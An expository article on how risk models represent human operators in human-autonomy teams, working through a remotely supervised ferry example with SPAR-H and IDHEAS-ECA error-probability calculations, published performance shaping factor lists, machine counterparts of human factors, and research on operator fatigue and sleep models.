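# Human performance variables in risk models of human-autonomy teams

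## Human-autonomy teams and how risk models represent people

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and at least one machine able to choose its own actions, that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Examples include a fleet of driverless taxis and the staff who help them when they have trouble, a pilot and the underwater vehicle that inspects the nets of a fish farm, and an uncrewed ship and its operators on land. Companies often build these systems to take people out of dangerous or tedious work, but the people usually move to a control room, and safety then depends partly on what they notice there and how soon they act. A risk model of the system therefore has to represent them as well as the sensors and software.

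Researchers disagree about what people and machines need in order to count as a team. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish automation, which does a narrow job that its designers programmed in advance, from autonomy, which has some authority to direct its own actions. They write that a pilot sets an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. Their requirements for a team include communication, readable intentions and a shared picture of the task. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* adds an element of social bonding, a requirement few control rooms would meet. Risk analysts use a looser definition. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, require the machine to have some degree of agency, interdependence and initiative,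 and to share a goal with the people. The looser definition suits risk analysis because, of all these features, only interdependence is needed for an accident.

The level of autonomy is how far a machine decides and acts without a person, placed on a stated scale. The same number can mean different things on different scales. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, trace the idea to a ten-level scheme from 1978 and describe the four degrees that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, later defined for ships. The IMO's third degree is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers aboard. Yang, Utne and Thieme (2018), in *A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture*, also use four levels,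 but their third is a vehicle that carries out its mission by itself unless a person overrides it.

Partly for this reason, an autonomy level alone is a poor starting point for a risk model. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, instead calls for a description of "modes of operation": which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what supervises each one, and where the supervisor sits. This is closer to what an analyst needs, because people fail at particular tasks and an autonomy level does not list them.

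### Three roles for the person

A small passenger ferry might cross a city harbour with no crew aboard while a remote operator (a person who supervises or controls a vehicle from elsewhere) sits in a control room on shore. On an ordinary crossing, the ferry holds its course, gives way to other boats and docks by itself. If a kayak drifts into its path and the ferry's software fails to classify it correctly, the operator's options depend on the role the designers assigned. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a shore control laboratory that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology runs to study this kind of supervision and handover.

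Under direct control, the operator steers the ferry over a communication link, and the machine does little more than carry out commands. Yang and colleagues describe the equivalent for an underwater vehicle. In manual mode, the pilot works the thrusters by joystick, corrects for waves and current, and keeps the tether from tangling, so the operation depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Road vehicles can also be controlled directly. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour.

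Under supervision with takeover, the ferry does the work and the operator watches. A takeover is when the person assumes control from the machine, whether or not the machine asked. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who weighs the incoming information and decides whether to step in, from an operator on standby, who waits until the system explicitly requests help. The difference changes which failures the person can catch. If the ferry's software misses the kayak and raises no alarm, a backup operator may still see it on the camera, while an operator on standby has no reason to look.

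In the advice role, the machine keeps control. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer specific requests from the company's driverless cars, and whose suggestions the driving system can use or reject. In February 2026 the company had about 70 of them on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio works only because they do not watch the cars continuously. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likewise says that its specialists supply information and advice but cannot drive the trucks. A ferry that used people in this role would stop in front of the kayak and send a picture ashore for staff to identify the object.

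These boundaries are less clear in law and in practice. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts watching the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions as remote driving, which would put the ferry's supervisor in the same class as someone steering with a joystick. For risk analysis, it is better to keep the two roles separate because they involve different errors. Yang and colleagues list manoeuvring errors during long, repetitive work for the manual pilot, and misreading the situation, overriding wrongly, and taking over too early or too late for the pilot of a more autonomous vehicle. One person may also move through several roles in an hour, so an analyst has to assign roles task by task. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a ship entering a difficult harbour, where the operator ashore either adjusts the automation's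 actions or takes direct control of individual functions.

### What a risk model contains

A risk model describes an undesired event, the paths that can lead to it, and the probability of each path. For the ferry, the event might be a collision. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the ferry meets something it cannot handle once in 1,000 crossings, that the operator fails to take over in time in one of 20 such cases, and that every failure ends in a collision. This path produces 5 collisions per 100,000 crossings. The operator is a barrier in this path because the problem starts elsewhere and the operator stops it in 19 of 20 cases.

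The operator can also cause a collision. Suppose that once in 1,000 crossings the operator takes over when nothing is wrong, and that one in 100 of these needless takeovers steers the ferry into another boat. That adds 1 collision per 100,000 crossings, for a total of 6.

The smaller path, in which needless takeovers cause collisions, is easy to leave out of a risk model, and omitting it can reverse a decision. Suppose the ferry company tells its operators to step in at the slightest doubt. Missed takeovers fall by half, which cuts collisions on the barrier path from 5 to 2.5. Needless takeovers rise fivefold, which raises collisions on the smaller path from 1 to 5. Total collisions rise from 6 to 7.5, but an analyst whose model represents the operator only as a barrier would conclude that the instruction halved the risk.

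The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant was there to help the car through an uncertain situation but contributed to the violation. The car's ability to reject bad advice was another safeguard, and it also failed. A rate cannot be calculated from one incident, and outsiders lack the data to calculate one because the companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene.

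Accident statistics are a poor guide to how often people prevent accidents compared with how often they cause them, because a collision that an alert officer prevented leaves no accident report. Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of ship collisions. Such figures contain almost no information about the collisions people prevented, so they do not show how many collisions autonomy would avoid, although people sometimes read them that way.

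Regulators rely on the barrier. Under the IMO's code, operators should always be able to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, so it does not apply to the ferry. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on a draft, finds a contradiction between calling a function autonomous and requiring human oversight of it. The contradiction seems manageable, since the code defines autonomy only "under specified conditions" and someone has to handle the other conditions. The words "without risk" are a harder problem for a risk analyst because, taken literally, they set the probability of a failed takeover at zero, a value no analyst can use in a model of real people.

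### Estimating the chance that a person fails

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for identifying human errors in a task and estimating their probability. Its central quantity is the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. In the invented example, the one-in-20 chance of missing a needed takeover is a human error probability of 0.05. "Operator error" is too vague for anyone to estimate its probability, so the error has to be defined more specifically, such as "fails to take control within 20 seconds of the alarm, in daylight, while supervising one ferry".

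The conditions enter as performance shaping factors, which are conditions of the person, task, team or organisation that raise or lower the human error probability. Many methods start from a standard probability for the type of task and multiply it according to these factors: if fatigue doubles the chance of error, 0.05 becomes 0.10. Analysts have published long lists of these factors, most of them for the control rooms of nuclear plants and similar installations. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also apply the idea to the machine, for instance by treating a vehicle's worn sensors or limited computing power as the counterpart of an operator's fatigue. They concede that validation remains difficult because few projects have collected data on remote supervision. Precise-looking probabilities for remote operators therefore deserve some suspicion.

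Multiplying factors one by one doesn't work well when they interact, so many analysts use a Bayesian network instead. This is a diagram of variables connected by arrows that form no loops, with probabilities that let analysts use evidence about one variable to update the others. A very small network for the ferry has three boxes, with arrows running from "fatigue" (rested or tired) and "alarm quality" (clear or poor) to "missed takeover" (yes or no).

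The lower box has a conditional probability table, which gives the chance of a missed takeover for each combination of operator state (rested or tired) and alarm quality (clear or poor) in the boxes above it. The four probabilities need not follow a simple rule. A clear alarm might almost completely offset an operator's tiredness, while a poor alarm and a tired operator together might raise the chance of a missed takeover far more than their separate effects would suggest.

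Evidence can also be used to reason against the arrows, from effects to causes, as a sensible investigator would. If the control room's log shows a missed takeover, the probability that the operator was tired rises. If an engineer then finds that the alarm was faulty, that probability usually falls part of the way back, because the faulty alarm already accounts for the miss.

### Four kinds of human variable

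Correa-Jullian and colleagues sort performance factors by origin: the organisation and its system, the individual agent, the situation, and the team. This helps identify who is responsible for a factor. But it groups skill with fatigue, even though skill takes months to build and a tired operator may be fit for work again after a night's sleep. For building a model, it helps more to sort variables by how long they last and where they fall in the chain of events.

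| Kind | Examples for the ferry operator | How it changes | What the ferry company can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting capabilities | Skill, eyesight, spatial ability | Over months or years | Select and train staff |
| Temporary states | Fatigue, workload, situation awareness | Within a shift, sometimes within seconds | Plan shifts, breaks and staffing |
| Features of the situation | Time available, complexity, alarm quality, delay on the link | From one event to the next, or when somebody redesigns the system | Change the equipment, the route or the number of ferries per operator |
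| Results | Late takeover, missed alarm, wrong manoeuvre | Known only once the event is under way | Nothing directly |

Waymo tests for lasting capabilities when it screens its remote assistants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. It also reports a median one-way delay on its link of about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 milliseconds from centres abroad. This delay is part of the situation, since it does not depend on who the assistant is.

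Among the temporary states, fatigue is a reduced ability to function caused by incomplete recovery from earlier work and waking activity. Workload is the demand of current tasks relative to the operator's capacity, so the same afternoon on the harbour can overload a novice and bore a veteran. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator relies on the machine and how reliable the machine is. It is the hardest of these to class as temporary, because it builds up over weeks like a skill, although it can collapse after one bad crossing. It counts as a state here because the operator's reliance at that moment is what matters in a takeover.

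Results have their own row because they are easily mistaken for causes. "Late takeover", for example, is a result that an analyst might include as a cause because it can be timed to the second and will probably predict collisions better than fatigue does. Suppose the analyst draws one arrow to "collision" from late takeover and another from fatigue, and sets the strength of the fatigue arrow from the overall difference in collisions between tired and rested operators. If fatigue causes collisions mainly by making takeovers late, the model counts that harm twice.

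The reverse mistake is at least as tempting. To make the comparison fair, an analyst might compare tired and rested operators only in cases where both took 25 seconds to respond. The two groups will then look much alike, because fatigue acts by slowing responses and the comparison has removed that difference. The company would conclude that it can leave its night shifts as they are.

Analysts can make a circular version of the error with situation awareness. Suppose an investigator writes "lost situation awareness" after a collision because the operator did not react to a kayak. If an analyst then enters that label as a cause of the failure to react, the reasoning is circular, because the failure is also the evidence for the label. To serve as a cause, situation awareness must be measured before the failure, or at least independently of it.

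A few variables are both causes and effects of operator performance. A late takeover, for example, leaves the operator under stress, which can impair the manoeuvre that follows. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so the analyst has to include stress as two nodes, one for before the alarm and one for after the takeover.

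## Lists of human variables and how analysts choose from them

Analysts usually choose human variables from a published list of performance shaping factors, keeping the ones that suit the task. These lists range from a single factor in some methods to 50 or more in others (Boring, 2010, *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote or funded all four lists below, mainly with nuclear plant crews in mind. An analyst studying a remotely supervised ferry therefore has to decide where in a list to put factors such as video link delay, and sometimes finds no obvious place.

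### Four published lists

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) has the shortest list. Its 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, has eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes screens and controls), fitness for duty (which includes fatigue) and work processes. The analyst rates each factor at one of several levels, and each level has a multiplier. For example, when the task is to diagnose a problem, the multiplier for procedures is 50 with no procedure, 1 with a normal procedure, and 0.5 with one that leads the operator through the diagnosis.

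The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG-1792), also from 2005, has fifteen factors. Its list is longer than SPAR-H's mostly because it splits some of the SPAR-H factors. It divides ergonomics into instrumentation, the human-system interface, access to equipment, special tools and special fitness needs, and it divides work processes into team dynamics, staffing and communications. It also separates the physical environment from workload, time pressure and stress. Training, procedures, time and complexity appear in both lists. The fifteenth factor is the consideration of realistic departures from the expected course of an accident, which Boring regards as a principle rather than something to measure.

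A longer list can still omit a factor that a shorter one includes. Good Practices has nearly twice as many factors as SPAR-H, but Boring found none that corresponds to SPAR-H's fitness for duty. An analyst who applied all fifteen Good Practices factors to the ferry's night shift might never consider whether the operator had slept.

The NRC's newer method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in October 2022, includes mental fatigue among its 20 factors. Five factors concern the environment, such as noise and visibility, three concern the system and its equipment, and five concern personnel: staffing, procedures, training, teamwork and work processes. The NRC groups the other seven under the task: the availability and reliability of information, familiarity with the scenario, complexity, multitasking and distraction, mental fatigue,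 time pressure and stress, and physical demands.

Before choosing factors in IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst identifies which mental function could fail: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, or coordination between teams. On the ferry, a dim camera picture mostly impairs detection, while an unfamiliar kind of software fault makes it harder to understand the situation. The NRC drew the supporting data from a large literature review of nuclear power and other industries, which makes the method somewhat easier to defend outside the nuclear industry.

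IDHEAS-ECA also removes the time available from the list. Instead, the analyst estimates probability distributions for the time the operator needs and the time the situation allows, then calculates the chance that the time needed exceeds the time allowed. This calculation suits takeovers, because an operator who needs 25 seconds and has 20 will fail even if well rested and well trained. The feeling of being rushed stays in the list as time pressure.

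Groth's 2009 dissertation, *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, arranges the factors in a hierarchy. The top level consists of the organisation, the team, the person, the machine, the situation, and stressors such as how urgent the situation seems to the operator. More specific factors sit below these. For example, the person category includes physical and psychological abilities, which are divided into fatigue and alertness.

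The hierarchy lets an analyst match the number of factors to the amount of data. Suppose a ferry company has records of 40 missed takeovers and wants to study five factors, each either good or bad. The five factors can combine in 32 ways, so the company would have about one missed takeover per combination and could learn almost nothing from them. If the analyst merges the five factors into two broader ones, there are four combinations with about ten cases each. Groth merged factors by using correlations and factor analysis on nuclear plant data, and produced models with six and nine factors.

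Merging variables loses information, and sometimes removes a variable that an analyst needs. Fatigue has its own entry in Groth's full hierarchy, but Boring found no counterpart to fitness for duty in the nine-factor version. The omission may be reasonable for Groth's data, but a company comparing night shifts with day shifts would have to add fatigue back.

| List | Number of factors | Place for fatigue | Treatment of time |
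|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | 8 | Within fitness for duty | One factor with a multiplier |
| Good Practices | 15, or 14 without the general principle | None of its own | One factor |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 20 | Mental fatigue | A separate probability, plus a factor for time pressure |
| Groth's hierarchy | Dozens, or 9 or 6 when collapsed | Its own entry in the full version, none in the nine-factor version | One factor in the full version, merged with other loads in the nine-factor version |

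### The SPAR-H calculation

SPAR-H is simple enough to work through by hand. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including the decision to act, and starts from an error probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out something simple, such as pressing a button, and starts from 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out. If both are included, the analyst adds the two resulting probabilities. This example covers only diagnosis, which usually has the larger error probability.

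The analyst multiplies the starting probability P₀ by the multipliers M₁ to M₈ for the eight factors:

P = P₀ × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₈

Suppose the ferry's operator has to recognise that the software has misread a kayak. The operator has been in the job for four months, which SPAR-H counts as low experience (under six months), with a multiplier of 10. Several unexpected alarms are sounding, so the analyst rates stress as high, with a multiplier of 2. The other six factors are normal and have a multiplier of 1. The error probability is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20.

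Now suppose that the operator is also tired enough to count as having degraded fitness, which has a multiplier of 5. The same formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 1.00, so the operator is certain to fail. With slightly worse conditions the result would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases in which three or more factors are worse than normal. If M is the product of all the multipliers, the corrected probability is

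P = (P₀ × M) ÷ (P₀ × (M − 1) + 1)

In this case M is 100, so P = 1.00 ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1.00 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50.

The correction amounts to applying the multipliers to the odds of failure instead of its probability. A probability of 0.01 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, which is a probability of just over one half. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

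Because the correction applies only when at least three factors are bad, adding a bad factor can lower the calculated error probability. For an operator with low experience (10) and barely enough time (10), the ordinary formula gives an error probability of 1.00. If the operator is also under high stress (2), the correction applies, with M = 200, and the probability falls to 0.67. An analyst can avoid this by using the corrected formula throughout, which gives 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it. The first ferry example would then come to 0.17 instead of 0.20.

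The multipliers are open to dispute. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, reviewed the method for the petroleum industry and thought that 10, the highest multiplier for experience, was very low. They propose 50 for an operator with no training on the task or the scenario, though they describe this as work in progress. If the ferry's operator has never practised with a misread kayak, that change alone raises the first result from 0.20 to 1.00.

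Other parts of the scale are specific to reactors. In SPAR-H, extra time for a diagnosis makes an operator ten times less likely to fail, but only if the time exceeds 30 minutes, which may be long enough for a ferry to cross the harbour and return.

Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to rate a factor only when they have enough information to judge it and it significantly influences the outcome. Otherwise its multiplier stays at 1, so the factor does not change the result. This is sensible in an industry with decades of records. But in a new type of control room, analysts know little about most of the factors, and following this advice would mean treating a factor nobody has studied as harmless. It would be safer to repeat the calculation with a plausible range of multipliers for each unknown factor.

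IDHEAS-ECA combines its factors differently. Three of them (information, familiarity and complexity) determine a base probability, and the other 17 modify it:

P = [1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)(1 − B₃)] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the three base problems, with probabilities B₁ to B₃, leads to failure. The second bracket adds up the amounts by which the modifying factors' weights W exceed 1. R is a recovery factor, which lowers the result when the operator is likely to notice and correct the error.

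With the SPAR-H numbers (a base probability of 0.01 and weights of 10, 2 and 5) and no recovery, the second bracket of this formula is 1 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 15, so the error probability is 0.15. SPAR-H gave 0.50 for the same tired, stressed and inexperienced operator. The gap here comes entirely from adding instead of multiplying, though a real IDHEAS-ECA analysis would use its own weights.

For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight developers and researchers of these methods to learn the reasons behind such formulas. The interviewees generally explained the form of their equations, often multiplication, as historical convention. The few papers that tested the form directly seemed to favour addition, so the choice between 0.15 and 0.50 rests more on habit than on evidence. Most of the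 interviewees also believed that the factors depend on one another, although most of the methods treat them as independent.

### How many factors an analyst needs

William Galyean, an analyst at Idaho National Laboratory, proposed in 2006 that three factors are enough: the individual, the organisation and the environment. His main reason was that three sufficiently different factors could avoid double counting.

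Boring tested whether the eight SPAR-H factors were correlated, using ratings that analysts had already made for 651 subtasks in 82 incident reports from American nuclear plants. For diagnosis, the correlation was 0.67 between available time and stress, 0.55 between experience and work processes, and 0.44 between ergonomics and fitness for duty. Boring concluded that the factors overlap and that Galyean's concern had some merit, but warned that the plants had written the reports themselves and often gave little detail about what people did.

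Two factors can be correlated because their definitions overlap or because one causes the other, so the correlations alone don't prove overlap. Having too little time makes people stressed, for example, so available time and stress would be correlated even if their definitions in SPAR-H didn't overlap. An analyst should rewrite or merge overlapping definitions, but should keep a cause and its effect as separate variables with an arrow between them.

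Both explanations are probably true for time and stress. Laumann and Rasmussen point out that the SPAR-H manual puts time pressure under stress, while another SPAR-H guideline also allows it under available time. It seems right to remove overlaps from the definitions first, as Groth did, so that any pattern left in the data would reflect real dependence between the factors.

Boring replies to Galyean that the number of factors should depend on the purpose of the analysis. When an analyst is looking for possible errors, a long list is a useful set of reminders. A few factors are enough for a rough first estimate of an error probability. A longer list can make the estimate more accurate, but only if good data support the multipliers.

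Longer lists are most useful to designers. If an analyst tells the ferry company that the "environment" in its control room is poor, the company does not know what to fix. Boring describes an experiment that split ergonomics into nine usability principles, such as good error messages and clearly marked exits, and gave each a multiplier of 10 when poor. Boring presents these multipliers only as an unvalidated proof of concept, and combining them would be absurd, since an interface that was poor on all nine principles would make errors a billion times more likely. A designer could still use the nine ratings to decide which parts of the screen to change.

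Short lists also leave more to judgement, because the analyst has to decide which broad factor a problem belongs to. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) discusses information overload, which is likely when one person watches several ships. SPAR-H counts overload indirectly, as a source of stress, while THERP, an older method, places it under complexity, and IDAC has a separate factor for it. Two careful analysts could choose different multipliers for the same overloaded operator.

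Procedures present a similar problem. SPAR-H rates the quality of a procedure under "procedures" but counts whether anyone follows it under "work processes". Laumann and Rasmussen note that a missing procedure has a multiplier of 50 and an unused one a multiplier of 5, although the operator is working without a procedure in both cases.

For most purposes, it makes sense to use both kinds of list. An analyst can go through a long list to identify what might go wrong, then merge related factors before calculating anything.

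### Machine counterparts and team factors

All of these lists describe people. Correa-Jullian and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the idea to machines. They introduced a team view of automated driving in 2024, and in 2025 they applied Groth and Mosleh's hierarchy to driverless cars and the remote operators who assist them. Remote operators differ from drivers mainly because they are physically cut off from the vehicle and depend on what its sensors and the link provide. The table lists the group's machine counterparts of the human variables, with invented examples for the ferry.

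| Human factor | Machine counterpart | Example for the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How the system divides its computing resources | Tracking 20 boats leaves little capacity for identifying a new one |
| Fatigue, alertness and physical abilities | Resource availability: the condition of sensors and software, energy, memory and processing power | Salt has dried on a camera lens |
| Experience and knowledge | System maturity: exposure to data, test results and the range of certified conditions | The training data contained few kayaks |
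| Skill | Quality of perception, decisions and control | The ferry docks badly in a crosswind |
| Bias | Skewed training data, weak algorithms or limited sensors | The software tends to classify low, slow objects as driftwood |
| Risk tolerance | Safety margins and the confidence thresholds that trigger a fallback | The ferry carries on unless it is very unsure what lies ahead |

The comparison can reveal weaknesses that the person and the machine share. A new operator and a newly developed ferry might both have had little exposure to kayaks. The operator would then be a poor backup in a situation where the ferry needs one. An analyst who rated only the operator's experience would miss this.

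But the analogy is imperfect in several ways. People vary, so one operator may be tired while others are alert, whereas vehicles running the same software have much the same abilities. Software that misreads kayaks will misread them on every ferry in the fleet, and several ferries may need help at once when kayaks are out. Correa-Jullian and colleagues note that they expect no individual variation within a fleet. This greatly affects risk, because failures that a model treats as independent will tend to occur together.

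A machine's maturity also differs somewhat from a person's experience, which usually grows with time on the job. An update can suddenly improve or worsen a machine's behaviour, and the operator's knowledge of the old version may then be misleading. Fatigue also applies poorly to machines, since a worn sensor doesn't recover with rest as a tired operator does.

Stress has no natural counterpart in a machine. The group suggests that "risk tolerance" more accurately describes the machine's side of stress and perceived urgency. But engineers choose a safety margin in advance, while stress builds during the event and may change the operator's behavior from one minute to the next.

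Analysts can also count machine faults twice. Most risk models of a ferry already include a failure rate for its cameras, so rating the machine's resource availability as poor because of the same cameras counts that fault again. The machine counterparts work better as a checklist for comparing the human and the machine than as a second set of multipliers.

The team factors describe something that neither member has alone. Correa-Jullian and colleagues cite research that found poor communication and coordination contribute more to accidents in complex operations than gaps in technical knowledge do. Role awareness, one of these factors, is each member's understanding of who is responsible for what. For example, the ferry might slow down near the kayak and wait for instructions while the operator assumes the ferry is handling the situation. Both are behaving as they normally would, but neither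 is dealing with the kayak. Correa-Jullian and colleagues think role awareness applies mainly to the people, because it depends on their training and on what they believe the machine can do.

Communication needs a narrower definition here than in everyday use. The group counts an alarm's format and content as system factors, because engineers fix them during design, and counts only the quality and effectiveness of the exchange as team factors. For example, a clear message that arrives after the operator has turned to another ferry is a team problem, even though the alarm is well designed.

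Coordination covers how the team members divide the work and time their actions. An analyst can measure it by how often the operator engages with the vehicle, how quickly each responds to the other, and how well they complete the task. These measurements should come from routine crossings, so that the analyst does not count a failure as its own cause.

Leadership becomes a factor when several operators share a fleet. If two ferries need help at once, someone has to decide which to help first, and if two operators send the same ferry different instructions, the system needs a rule for which to follow. The number of vehicles per operator affects how often these conflicts occur. The group classes that ratio as an organisational factor because the company sets it.

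### Four tests for choosing variables

Ramos and colleagues drew on earlier research, including work by Groth and Boring, to collect rules for choosing factors. An analyst can reduce these rules to three tests of a candidate variable and add a fourth based on the model's purpose.

One test for including a variable is whether it affects the particular task being modeled. Ramos and colleagues repeat an example in which a tired maintenance worker returns a broken pump to service. The worker's tiredness affects the control room operator only through the pump. Likewise, if a tired technician leaves a ferry's camera out of focus, picture quality belongs in the model of the operator. The technician's fatigue belongs earlier in the causal chain, and only if the company wants to examine its maintenance shifts.

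The second test is whether anyone can observe the variable. No instrument measures fatigue directly, but a shift log records when the operator started work, and the operator can report the previous night's sleep. Ramos and colleagues add that a direct measure isn't necessarily better than an indirect one. Different analysts would apply a good measure in the same way. For this reason, "safety culture" is hard to use in a model of a single takeover, however much it matters to the company as a whole.

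To test whether two variables are distinct, the analyst can try to describe a case in which one is good and the other bad. This is easy for available time and stress, because an operator can have plenty of time and still be frightened, or have five seconds and stay calm. It is much harder for "poor communication" and "ineffective exchange of information", so the analyst should merge them. Neutral names make the test easier to apply. Groth recommends them, for example "training" instead of "lack of training", so that the model can also show what helps an operator succeed.

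Finally, analysts can ask whether a decision could change the variable. A company can change its shifts, its alarms and the number of ferries per operator, so these deserve more detail than an operator's general temperament, which it can do little about after hiring. But this test shouldn't exclude everything outside the company's control, such as the weather, because the company can still cancel a crossing in bad weather.

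Some variables also have to stay in the model because omitting them would distort the estimated effects of the others. Operators are more likely to be tired at night, and kayaks are harder to see in the dark. If the model includes fatigue but not darkness, its estimate of fatigue's effect will include some of the misses that darkness caused. The company may then change its shift schedule instead of buying the thermal camera it needs.

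## Fatigue, workload and boredom

Fatigue comes from incomplete recovery, workload from the tasks in hand, and boredom from having too little to do or repeating the same thing. A ferry operator who has slept for nine hours can be bored after an hour of watching an empty harbour, and an operator who is busy with three ferries can be exhausted. Lists of performance shaping factors tend not to separate the three clearly. Ramos and colleagues point out that an analyst using SPAR-H would have to treat boredom as part of stress or of fitness for duty, which already includes fatigue. Fatigue and boredom need different remedies, because a few good nights' sleep will cure fatigue but won't give a bored operator more to do, while a second ferry might relieve boredom but won't make up for lost sleep.

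It can be hard to tell whether an operator is fatigued or bored. Akhtar and Utne (2014), in *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts*, do not count boredom as a kind of fatigue, but they acknowledge that it looks much like the fatigue caused by long, monotonous work. In the fatigue-related groundings they studied, conditions were often monotonous and the officer had overlooked the shallows or fallen asleep. The collisions more often involved badly timed decisions, misunderstandings between the ships' crews and panic at the end. Ramos and colleagues expect officers who move to a control room ashore to be less fatigued, because they can rest properly between shifts, but more bored.

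### Sleep, the body clock and time on watch

An operator's fatigue depends on recent sleep, the time of day and how long the operator has been working. Project Horizon's *Fatigue at Sea* (2011) measured all of these in 90 ships' officers, who spent a week standing watches in simulators in Sweden and Britain. The officers rated their sleepiness every hour from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Among deck officers in Sweden who worked six hours on and six hours off, the average rose from 3.7 after an hour on watch to 5.1 at the end. Across the project, sleepiness peaked between 4 and 8 in the morning. When the researchers kept the six-hour group awake through one rest period, its average on the next watch was 6.7, compared with 4.6 on a normal one.

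The project also used the psychomotor vigilance test, the standard reaction-time test in sleep research. Targets appear at random intervals for five or ten minutes, and the person presses a button as soon as each one appears. Researchers record the average reaction time and the number of lapses, usually defined as responses slower than half a second. After the lost rest period, the six-hour group's average reaction time rose from 289 to 339 milliseconds. Officers who worked four hours on and eight off slowed less, from 283 to 306 milliseconds, but their lapses rose from 0.9 to 2.3 per test.

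A delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters to an operator who has 20 seconds to take over a ferry. Lapses matter more, because they suggest that the person was not attending at all, and a long one could use up much of that time. Electrodes on the officers' heads showed that about 40 per cent of the officers in Sweden fell asleep for at least 20 seconds on the night watch.

Despite these figures, Project Horizon found few consistent differences in how well the officers handled traffic or followed the collision rules. In one close encounter, the six-hour team that worked from midnight scored higher than the team that relieved it. Perhaps an approaching ship is interesting enough to make tired officers more alert. A remote operator who has to notice a silent fault has no such stimulus, so the reaction-time test may predict performance better in supervision than in ship handling.

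The causes of fatigue also interact. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* compared people on normal sleep with people on restricted sleep. At a good time on the body clock and soon after waking, their average reaction times were nearly the same (306 milliseconds on normal sleep and 297 on restricted sleep). At a bad time on the body clock and after many hours awake, the averages were 571 milliseconds on normal sleep and 2,614 on restricted sleep. Reaction times behind the last figure varied enormously between tests, so a minority of very slow responses probably accounts for much of it. Even so, a model with a single multiplier for "short sleep" would overestimate the harm in the afternoon and greatly underestimate it before dawn.

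### Turning a work schedule into predicted alertness

A biomathematical model of fatigue takes a schedule of work and sleep and predicts alertness hour by hour. Many of these models build on the two-process model of sleep, which combines a daily wave for the body clock with a "sleep pressure" that builds up during waking hours and drains away during sleep. If S₀ is the pressure at the start of a period, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after t hours the pressure S is

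awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

The commonly used constants of 18.2 and 4.2 hours make pressure drain much faster than it builds. If the ferry's operator goes to bed with a pressure of 0.62, eight hours of sleep reduce it to 0.09, but five hours reduce it only to 0.19. The model then subtracts the pressure from the body-clock wave, so predicted alertness is lowest when the operator has been awake for a long time and the wave is at its early-morning low.

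This simple version can seriously underestimate the effects of prolonged sleep restriction. If the operator sleeps five hours every night, the pressure at bedtime levels off at about 0.73 within three days, and the model predicts no further decline in performance, but real people keep getting worse. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses in a group allowed five hours a night increased 2.7 times as fast in the second week as in the first, while the rate hardly changed in a group allowed six and a half hours. Newer models therefore add a slower process to represent sleep debt that builds up over weeks.

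Flynn-Evans, Kirkley and colleagues (2020) tested four models that predict performance, three of them designed to handle long-term sleep loss, in *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions*. Twenty people lived in a NASA habitat for up to 45 days, with five hours in bed on weeknights and eight at weekends, and took the reaction-time test five times a day on 15 of the days. All four models followed the group's average lapses reasonably well, although the researchers had first rescaled the predictions to fit the group's results. For individuals, the correlation between predicted and actual lapses was only 0.10 to 0.18. Some people performed steadily throughout, while others were performing poorly within a week.

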